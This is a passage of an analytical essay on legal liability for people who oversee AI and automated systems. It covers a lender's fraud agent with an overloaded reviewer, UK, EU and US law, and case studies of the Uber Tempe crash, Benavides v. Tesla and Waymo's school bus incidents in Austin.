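
| Who pays for the harm | What changes | Remaining harm | Cost of staff | Total |
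|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customers | Nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The overseer | More effort | $950,000 | $0 | $950,000 |
| The lender | Smaller caseload | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| The lender, which also gets its overseer to make more effort | Both | $550,000 | $200,000 | $750,000 |

The smaller caseload pays for itself only if the lender is liable. The table leaves out the cost of the overseer's effort and assumes that the two savings can be added together. In practice, her effort would probably save more if she had fewer cases.

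Partial liability may not be enough. The smaller caseload prevents $400,000 of harm but costs the lender $200,000, so the lender saves money overall only if it pays for more than half of the harm. The same applies if the lender is fully liable but some customers never claim. If customers claim for 40% of the harm, the smaller caseload saves the lender $160,000, which is less than it costs, so the lender will keep the larger one.

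It matters whom the law makes liable, even if an overseer can ask for higher pay or fewer cases before she takes the job. Such bargaining could work if she knew the agent's error rate and could afford to turn the job down, but the lender usually knows far more about the agent than an applicant does. She also can't pay $950,000 a year. If she has $40,000 in savings, she would lose no more to a judgment for $1,000,000 than to one for $100,000, and the customers would bear most of the harm.

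The lender need not be liable for every mistake to have the right incentive. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

A smaller caseload would cost the lender $200,000 and prevent $400,000 of expected harm, so the lender is negligent for not providing it. This helps the customer only if the court examines the caseload as well as what the employee did that morning. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the court doesn't have to examine the caseload, and the lender must decide whether reducing it is worth the money.

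### Which laws already reach the role's designer

Lawmakers often add a human to an automated process without deciding what the human is for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A system meant to combine the strengths of both can have weaknesses that neither had alone. A human might be there to correct errors, slow a process down, treat people with dignity, or take the blame, and someone who is there to take the blame doesn't need to be able to correct anything. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to specify the human's role and to regulate the human and the machine as one system, as regulators do with railways and nuclear reactors.

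Few liability laws were written with AI overseers in mind, but several apply to the people who design the work. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car immunity from some prosecutions. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. California's AB 316 limits the defenses available to companies that develop or use AI. Employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes. The UK's senior managers regime and the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Park* hold executives personally responsible for failures in the areas they run.

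| Law | Who pays | What someone must show | What the overseer still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The insurer compensates victims and may recover the money from the manufacturer | To claim immunity, the person must show that the car was driving itself and that no deadline to take over had passed | To be awake, sober, licensed and ready to take over |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including an AI developer | A defect, damage and a causal link, but no fault | Nothing under the Directive, though national law may impose duties |
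| Employer liability | The employer | That an employee was at fault while doing the job | Reasonable care and, in some countries, part of the damages |
| California's AB 316 | Whoever is liable under other law | The usual elements of the claim; the defendant can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | The same as before |
| UK senior managers regime | The manager, as a fine | That the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps | Integrity and due skill, care and diligence |
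| *United States v. Park* | The executive, as a criminal penalty | That the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so | Only what she has the power to do |

### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

The British Act calls this person the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in a position to control a car that the government has authorised to drive itself, but who is not controlling it. While the car is driving itself, they commit no offence through the way it drives. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, they don't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but not a phone.

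The immunity normally ends if the car issues a proper request for the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The manufacturer must therefore allow enough time for someone to prepare to take control and then take it. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds, but an international regulation on lane-keeping systems requires at least ten. If nobody takes over, the car must still handle the situation safely, and the person keeps their immunity for any offence that results if it doesn't.

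A person can also be immune after taking control. Suppose the car hands back control as it speeds towards a red light, too late for a careful and competent driver to stop. The driver commits no offence, because the car created the situation and the driver did nothing wrong afterwards. This is close to the principle that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability.

The Act also divides the burden of proof. A defendant must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no deadline to take over had passed. If the deadline had passed but they argue that the car failed to cope safely, they only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove their claim beyond reasonable doubt. This makes sense because the company that built the car will understand the failure much better than the defendant.

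The other exceptions to the immunity are for not paying tolls, leaving the car badly parked, and tampering with it so that it drives itself where it shouldn't, all of which an ordinary person can avoid.

The immunity protects people who wait for a request, but not those with the harder job of watching a machine continuously. The driver of a car with a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot remains the driver and can be prosecuted whenever they fail to notice a hazard. The immunity also covers only criminal offences. The car's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from others at fault, including the manufacturer.

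If a journey needs nobody in the driver's seat, a licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing it. The Department for Transport expects some operators to hire other companies for maintenance or remote operations, but those operators will keep ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility for oversight.

Nobody can rely on the immunity yet. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the government to implement the whole Act, including the system for authorising cars, in the second half of 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but much of the framework still depends on secondary legislation. The safety principles that will guide authorisation must also go before Parliament, and the minister Lightwood (2026) promised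 in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that this would happen in 2027.

### European product liability, and what it leaves out

Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the Directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses.

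A developer owes the victim the same amount even if a careless overseer also contributed to the harm. The developer may have a claim under national law against others at fault, but the victim doesn't have to wait for the outcome. A victim could also argue that an AI system is defective if nobody could oversee it properly under foreseeable working conditions, though a court would have to accept that argument.

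The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the start date from 10 December, the date in the original text. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

The new rules would not help the lender's customer. They cover death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss such as a fee for late rent. They also apply mainly to those who make and supply a product. A deployer that only uses an AI system is not its manufacturer, although it may become one if it substantially modifies the system and puts it into service. The customer would have to rely on national law, which usually means proving somebody was at fault.

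The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to make this easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The EU has since withdrawn the proposal (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*). Even if it had passed, it might not have helped people harmed by a decision that an overseer approved. Its preamble excluded cases where the AI only gave advice and a human then made an assessment and acted on it, because a court could trace the damage to the human. For a nominal overseer who approves everything, this would have wrongly focused the law on the overseer rather than on those who designed the role.

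### Proving fault when the signer had no control

Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an article by Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta on how Spanish and French fault law should treat a person who signs decisions but doesn't control them. She proposes four material conditions of control: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. The court should ask whether the person had this control and whether they used it. Records help to prove the four conditions, but she doesn't make them a fifth, because an overseer whose work is well documented can still lack control.

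Bad oversight creates liability only if it caused the harm. If the person who signed had no control, the court has to find out who controlled the relevant technical, organisational and decision-making conditions, rather than automatically holding the deployer or developer liable. Breaking the AI Act's oversight rules may help to show that a company fell below the expected standard of care, but in her view it should not be enough to establish liability.

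Causation is hard to prove because even good overseers miss some errors. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing a chance to avoid harm. In the lender's trials, one overloaded employee caught 36 of 100 seeded errors in February, and four employees with enough time caught 91 in April. Suppose a wrongful hold on a payment got through in February and cost a customer 2,000 euros. Assuming the April team would have caught every error the first employee caught, it would also have caught 55 of the 64 she missed. The customer therefore lost an 86% chance of avoiding the harm, worth about 1,720 euros.

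A court that asks only whether better staffing would probably have prevented the harm would award the full 2,000 euros. If the lost chance had been 40%, that court would award nothing, but the customer would still recover 800 euros under loss of chance. The doctrine therefore matters most for errors that are hard to catch even in a well-designed role.

### Employers and executives

An employer is generally liable if an employee carelessly harms somebody in the course of her work. This gets the victim paid, but the claim usually requires the employee to have been at fault. If the lender's employee did everything she could with 96 seconds a case, she may not have been at fault, and the customer would then have to argue that the lender itself was negligent in assigning 300 cases a day. If the court doesn't consider the workload, it may find the employee careless because it has no other way to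 compensate the customer.

Whether employees are personally liable varies by country. In France, the Cour de cassation ruled in 2000 that an employee who stays within the limits of the job is not personally liable to third parties. In Spain, a victim can sue the employee as well as the employer, and an employer who has paid damages can try to recover them from the employee. An overloaded reviewer could therefore face a personal claim in Spain but not in France.

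California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law keeps other defences, including evidence that someone else was at fault, so a deployer could still blame its overseer. Mock jurors have sometimes moved blame from an AI to its user when the AI could not bear it. The law would be fairer to overseers if courts also considered who decided what the overseer could do when they compare the parties' faults.

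Rules for executives come closer to this. Britain's senior managers regime requires banks and many other financial firms to state which senior manager is responsible for what. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager in charge of that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved to a new IT system that left many customers unable to use their accounts, and he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly.

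A similar case against the lender could start with its design file, in which the chief operating officer accepted the failed test. The regulator would then have to show that the six-week exception was not a reasonable step. The regime punishes the manager but doesn't compensate the customer, so it can only supplement the lender's own liability.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the criminal conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in one of the company's warehouses, in Baltimore. Park, who was fined $250, said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. To convict him, the government had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. He knew from an earlier warning about another warehouse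 that he could not simply rely on the people below him.

The court also recognised a defence for executives who were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If an executive produces evidence of this, the government has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they did have the power. The British Act divides the burden of proof in much the same way when a self-driving car fails to cope. The ruling concerns food and drug law and does not give overseers a general defence, but its reasoning suits them. An overseer who claims to have been powerless should have to produce some evidence, such as a log of attempted overrides, and the party with the power and the records should then have to answer it.

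### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has divided fault between a careless overseer and the company that designed his role. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

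In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. McGee had already settled with the victims, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation, so the victims could not collect the other 67% from Tesla.

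McGee had the means to stop the car, so he was not a nominal overseer. He admitted that he was speeding and looking for his phone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that he was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. A jury still held a company partly responsible for the overseer's role, even though he had plainly failed in it.

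The victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside his lane. Geofencing and the camera are part of the oversight role's design because they determine where a person has to supervise the machine and what happens when that person stops supervising, but McGee could not have added either.

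The Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane might have caused other crashes by reacting to imaginary obstacles. It expects such verdicts to act as an "innovation tax" that keeps safety technology off the market. The objection has some merit, because if a driver-assistance system prevents ten crashes and contributes to one, its maker may have to pay for the one and gets nothing from the people who never crashed. But under one of the tests in Florida law, a court considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A court that applies this test carefully won't make a company pay for leaving out a feature that would have done more harm than good.

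Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that punitive damages are not available when a company complied with industry standards and somebody else was mainly at fault, and that even if they were available, the Constitution would cap them at the amount of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

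The outcome matters for how much a company stands to gain from improving an overseer's role. If we measure the proposed limits against Tesla's own share of the compensation, they would give:

| Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total | As a share of the victims' losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $43 million | 33% |
| Equal to Tesla's compensation | $85 million | 66% |
| Three times Tesla's compensation | $170 million | 132% |
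| The jury's award | $243 million | 188% |

The lender in the earlier example would pay for a smaller caseload only if it bore more than half of the harm. A company that always paid 33% would not make that investment, even though it would be worth twice its cost. This doesn't prove that $200 million is the right amount. Economists usually justify damages above the actual loss by the chance that a company escapes liability in other cases, and nobody knows that chance for Autopilot. Tesla had resolved many earlier lawsuits or had them dismissed before trial. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking.

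Victims may also struggle to show what the overseer could have done, because the company holds the evidence. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist.

### Objections to shifting liability

Some people worry that careless overseers would escape liability. In the lender's example, this would lose at most the $50,000 that extra effort would save, compared with $400,000 from the smaller caseload. The lender would also have a strong reason to prevent that loss, because it pays for the harm. It can train, supervise or dismiss a careless employee, so it is better placed to prevent carelessness than a court that sees one case years later. The legal system could still keep some personal liability for serious misconduct. Under the sliding scale used by German courts,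 employees who cause damage at work usually pay nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and most or all of the damage for gross negligence or intent.

There is also a good case for giving an overseer a few personal duties that she can meet under any workload. She should be fit for work, act on obvious errors she has noticed, and report an overload honestly. She shouldn't falsify records or disable safeguards. The British Act similarly removes immunity from a user-in-charge who tampers with the car. A duty to catch every error is different, because her ability to meet it depends on other people's decisions. Removing all legal blame might make some overseers less attentive, but these duties and the lender's own supervision should limit that risk.

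Companies may also respond by removing humans altogether. Suppose the lender's review team costs $400,000 a year. If the lender pays for all harm, it will keep the team if the team prevents $700,000 of harm a year, but drop it if the team prevents only $300,000. Dropping the team is reasonable as long as the lender still compensates the customers. But removing the humans may also remove the liability, because a claim that depends on an employee's fault may fail if no employee was involved. The lender should therefore be liable for a wrongful freeze on the same terms whether a person or an agent made the decision. AB 316 helps by blocking the defense that the AI acted alone.

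Liability can't solve this problem by itself if many victims never claim. If customers claim for only half of their losses, a team that prevents $700,000 of harm saves the lender $350,000. The lender will drop the team if it costs more than $350,000, even if it costs less than the harm it prevents. In that case, the law has to require oversight directly, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, or let a regulator impose fines for harm that nobody claims for.

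A company could try to use contracts to shift the loss back to its employees. English law once allowed this even without a special clause. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had injured his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father, then recovered the money from the son in the company's name. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, but an agreement between insurers is weak protection. California's Labor Code goes further by making employers cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs, and an employee can't sign that right away.

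Other legislatures could adopt a similar rule for overseers, with exceptions for serious misconduct. The rule should cover contractors, because a company might otherwise hire its reviewers through an agency and argue that it doesn't employ them. Britain's plan to keep the licensed operator responsible for work it contracts out is a useful model.

Contracts between companies are less of a problem. A lender and a developer can negotiate, buy insurance and change the system, so they can reasonably agree on who bears which loss. An insurer might ask for the results of a seeded-error trial before it sets a price. But their agreement must not reduce what the victim can recover. The Product Liability Directive does not let manufacturers limit their liability to victims by contract. It allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover its losses from a small company that supplied software for the product,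 according to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*.

Developers and deployers will disagree about who designed the role. The lender may complain that the developer's screen hid the customer's message, while the developer replies that no screen would help someone with 300 cases a day. Both may be right, but the customer shouldn't have to resolve their dispute. Each company should therefore be liable to her for the full loss if its own decisions contributed to it, and the companies can then settle their shares between themselves. Lawyers call this joint and several liability, and the Directive uses it when several companies are liable for the same damage.

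Dividing the loss by fixed percentages can weaken everyone's incentives. If the lender and the developer each pay half, the smaller caseload saves the lender exactly the $200,000 it costs, so the lender has no reason to adopt it. A better rule bases liability on whether each company took the precautions that were worth their cost. If the developer provided a complete screen and a working stop button, and told the lender how many cases one person could review, a lender that exceeded that number pays for the whole loss. If the lender kept to that number but the screen hid the evidence, the developer pays. They should share the loss only if both fell short.

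This rule gives the companies a reason to write down who controls what before the system goes live. A contract could state the tested time per case, the maximum caseload, what the screen must show, and who has to repeat the trial after an update. If the developer sold the agent with a promise that one person could supervise 300 freezes a day, the lender should keep a record of that promise.

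## Judging an overseer's part after harm

Good records and clear contracts don't guarantee a fair judgement, because everyone who reads the file after an accident already knows how the case ended. They know which of the day's decisions mattered, but the overseer didn't know that at the time. An investigator can limit this problem by establishing what happened before anyone discusses fault.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

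Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured its effect on judgements of negligence. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those judging in advance, 24% thought a flood was likely enough to justify the precaution, while 57% of those judging after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Warning participants about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

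Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the reviewer knows exactly what the decision maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to judge a physician's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision worse if they were told the patient died, although the odds were the same either way.

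After a wrongful freeze, hindsight bias makes the warning signs look obvious. Suppose the customer had bought a train ticket the day before, which now seems to prove that she was travelling. The lender can check how strong that evidence was by counting similar cases. If 200 proposed freezes that quarter involved a recent ticket and 12 of them were wrongful, the ticket indicated a 6% chance of an error. To limit outcome bias, the lender can have someone judge the decision without knowing how it turned out. This is safer than asking reviewers to ignore the outcome, since the warning in the flood experiment didn't work.

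### The procedure

The investigator should first secure the records, including logs, video, software versions, account permissions and the day's workload, before anyone can alter or overwrite them. Copies that the company doesn't control are especially valuable. The overseer should give her account before she sees the recordings or reads the news, because afterwards she may not be able to separate what she noticed from what she has since learned.

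The next task is to draw up a timeline with one column for what happened and another for what the overseer could see. Anything that appears only in the first column can't count against her.

The investigator then asks whether the overseer could have prevented the harm. To do so, she needed an action that her permissions allowed, that would have taken effect in time, and that would have worked. If she had no such action at that moment, the investigator should look for an earlier one, such as reporting an overload. Even if she had one, she may not deserve blame, because she may have had no good reason to take it.

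Safety investigators use the substitution test to decide whether a person should be blamed for a mistake. The psychologist James Reason popularised it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), crediting Neil Johnston, who wrote about aviation safety. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone equally qualified and well motivated, in the same circumstances and with the same information. If the substitute would probably have made the same mistake, blaming the individual is likely to hide a fault in the system.

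Colleagues who answer this question after an accident are also biased by hindsight, and may be loyal to the person or eager to distance themselves. It is better to give several of them the case without telling them what it is, and count how many make the same decision. The test also can't detect a bad habit that the whole team shares. If everyone approves cases unread, the substitute would too. That is still unacceptable, and the investigator has to find out why the organisation allowed the habit to spread.

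Once the investigator knows what limited the overseer, they need to find out who set each limit and when. This includes who chose the number of cases, who approved the screen, and whether anyone had known about the problem for months. The questions asked about the overseer also apply to these people, including what they knew at the time and what they could have changed.

Finally, the investigator should report cause separately from blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board works this way. Its regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties, and US law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide mistakes. A company can't give its own report that legal protection, but it can have different people decide on discipline and record it in a separate document.

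### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data, its cameras and her phone records:

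| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
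| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down; no alert sounds |
| About 1 | Braking remains suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering disengages the software | Begins to steer left |

Every time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second, without alerting her that one had begun.

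Vasquez could do almost nothing by the time she looked up, but she could have done a great deal earlier. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would bring it from 44 miles an hour to a stop in about 22 metres. If we assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car would travel another 30 metres before the brakes came on. To stop in time, she would have had to start reacting about 2.6 seconds before the impact. The radar had detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. A later reaction could still have reduced the speed of the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

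The result of the substitution test depends on when the substitute takes over. A qualified operator who took the seat ten seconds before the crash and watched the road would probably have saved Herzberg. But another employee who had spent months in the job, alone at night with a car that usually drove well, might also have become less attentive. The board called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from trusting a system to work. Streaming a television show is more than letting one's mind wander, though. Vasquez had put the phone in place at the start of the trip, and Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

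We can't tell how many of her colleagues did the same, partly because Uber, the board found, rarely used the recordings from the camera pointed at each operator to check whether they followed procedure. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving, without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber told the board that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

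The board named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The order can mislead readers because it does not rank the parties by guilt. Watching the road might have prevented the death, but so might a second operator or better software.

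Only the operator faced criminal charges. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Prosecutors must prove that a particular defendant committed a particular offence, which was always easier to do for one person's conduct in one car than for a company's decisions over several months. Vasquez was not an overseer in name only, and her conviction can be fair. But nobody who removed the second operator or neglected the recordings faced charges, so the case still partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. In a fair account, Vasquez is responsible for not watching the road, and Uber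 is responsible for creating a role in which one person's distraction was enough to let the car kill someone.

### The Waymo car and the school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way stopped. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other cars then drove past the bus, and the Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, followed by one more car, and nobody was hurt.

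The board described the information in this account as preliminary. Two days after its release, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet wrongly headlined an article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the article acknowledged further down that the board had yet to determine the probable cause. No final report had appeared by early December 2026. The self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so it may not come out until 2027 or early 2028.

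The assistant gave the wrong answer while the car was stationary and waiting for advice. A "Yes" would presumably have kept it there. In that respect the assistant had more power than Vasquez did when she looked up, because nothing was about to happen unless the assistant answered incorrectly.

But the answer can't explain why Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA that December, Waymo blamed a software release from the previous August. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. The report doesn't mention remote assistants.

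Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November. A week later, an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's school district had requested after documenting 19 incidents involving school buses (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the request (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). An incident in January came eight weeks after the correction, and another followed on 25 March (Talk1370, 2026, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*).

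In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had been adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported finishing the work (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

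Waymo's safety chief has also argued that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and that none of the incidents involved a collision (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Human drivers commit most of the violations in Austin, where the district counted thousands that school year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Both could be right, since a car can break this rule more often than people do and still be better at avoiding a child. We can't judge from either comparison whether the assistant acted carelessly.

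To judge the assistant's part, an investigator would have to know what the assistant saw. The board's preliminary account doesn't describe the picture on the assistant's screen, how clearly it showed the stop arms, how old it was, or how long the assistant took to answer. The question was also ambiguous, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. An assistant who had just watched four cars drive past might reasonably have doubted that the signals were on. That doubt would not excuse someone who could plainly see flashing lights and answered without looking properly.

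Waymo could run the substitution test by sending the same clip from its recordings, with the same question and delay, to 40 other assistants during their normal work. Their answers would not reach a car. If two of them said "No", the error rate would probably lie between 1% and 17%, and the first assistant's mistake would look unusual. If 25 said "No", the fault would lie mainly in the picture or the question. The five human drivers who passed the bus are not a useful comparison, because they may have seen the signals and ignored them.

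Whatever the result, Waymo had decided that a single "No" was enough to send the car past the bus. It could have kept the car stopped until the stop arms folded in, or asked a second assistant to confirm. Waiting would have taken a minute or so, and a wrong answer could have killed a child. Koopman mentions other precautions, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using tracking apps to avoid buses. By January, Waymo also knew that its cars had trouble with school buses, so it had good reason not to rely on one person's answer.

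He also warns against drawing conclusions before the board finishes its analysis. The evidence so far indicates that the assistant had a real chance to prevent this violation, and that Waymo's design let one wrong answer undo the car's correct decision to stop.

### One wrongful freeze

Suppose the customer who complained to the lender in October had lost access to her account on 12 March. At that time, one employee still handled 300 cases a day, and the agent was supposed to hold only suspicious payments. The investigator's timeline looks like this:

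| When | What happened | What the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | The customer told her branch that she was going to Portugal | Nothing |
| 10 March | A software update removed the rule that limited the agent to holding payments | Nothing; holds and freezes used the same button |
| 12 March, 10:14 | The agent proposed freezing her account | 24 cases waiting ahead of it |
| 10:52 | The employee opened the case | Card payments in Lisbon and the agent's summary |
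| 10:53 | She approved the freeze after 70 seconds | An unopened account history, which showed a similar trip in August |
| 13 March | The customer's rent payment failed | Nothing |

The employee could have prevented the harm. She could have opened the account history with one click, and the lender's records show that by then a refusal was enough to keep an account open. If the investigators stopped there, they would conclude that she had failed to do her job.

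However, she had time to check only 120 of her 300 cases properly. The investigator therefore has to ask whether anything about this case gave her a reason to include it in the 120. If the amount was unusually large or the agent had reported low confidence, a careful employee might have chosen it. If it looked like all the others, she could have left it unchecked however sensibly she divided her time.

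The lender gives the case, mixed with ordinary ones, to 20 experienced fraud investigators who know nothing of the complaint. Ten work at 96 seconds a case, and one of them refuses the freeze. The other ten work at four minutes a case, and eight of them refuse it. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the workload explains the mistake much better than the employee's character. A small lender might have only three or four colleagues to ask, and should treat their answers as weaker evidence.

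The cause report can then state that the agent ignored the customer's earlier trip, that the branch's message never reached the screen, that the update removed a safeguard, and that the employee approved the freeze without enough time to check it properly. A separate accountability report names the head of operations, who set the workload, and the chief operating officer, who accepted it until 23 March on condition that the agent could not freeze accounts. Whoever released the update without testing whether that condition still held has the most to explain. The employee has to say whether she noticed the word "freeze" and whether she reported the overload.

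An employee who approved the same freeze in nine seconds in late April would have little excuse, because there were 75 cases a day, two cases were waiting and the screen had passed its test, but the lender would still owe the customer her money.

### Telling the public what the overseer could not have done

A company that explains such a case should describe the employee's decision and her working conditions together. The board's account of the Austin incident included the assistant's answer but not what the assistant could see, which made it easy to write a headline about human error. The lender might publish something like this:

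> On 12 March we wrongly froze a customer's account. Our AI system proposed the freeze and an employee approved it. We had set a workload that gave her about a minute and a half for each case, although our own tests had shown that a proper check takes four minutes. A software update had also removed a safeguard that should have prevented the freeze.

The statement avoids claiming that nobody could have caught the error, which would be untrue and would also excuse the managers. It also gives readers another cause to replace the one they may already have in mind. In a 1994 experiment on a fictional warehouse fire, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found that people kept relying on a retracted explanation, but less when the correction offered an alternative. So "Our employee was not at fault" is probably weaker than a sentence saying who was responsible for the workload.

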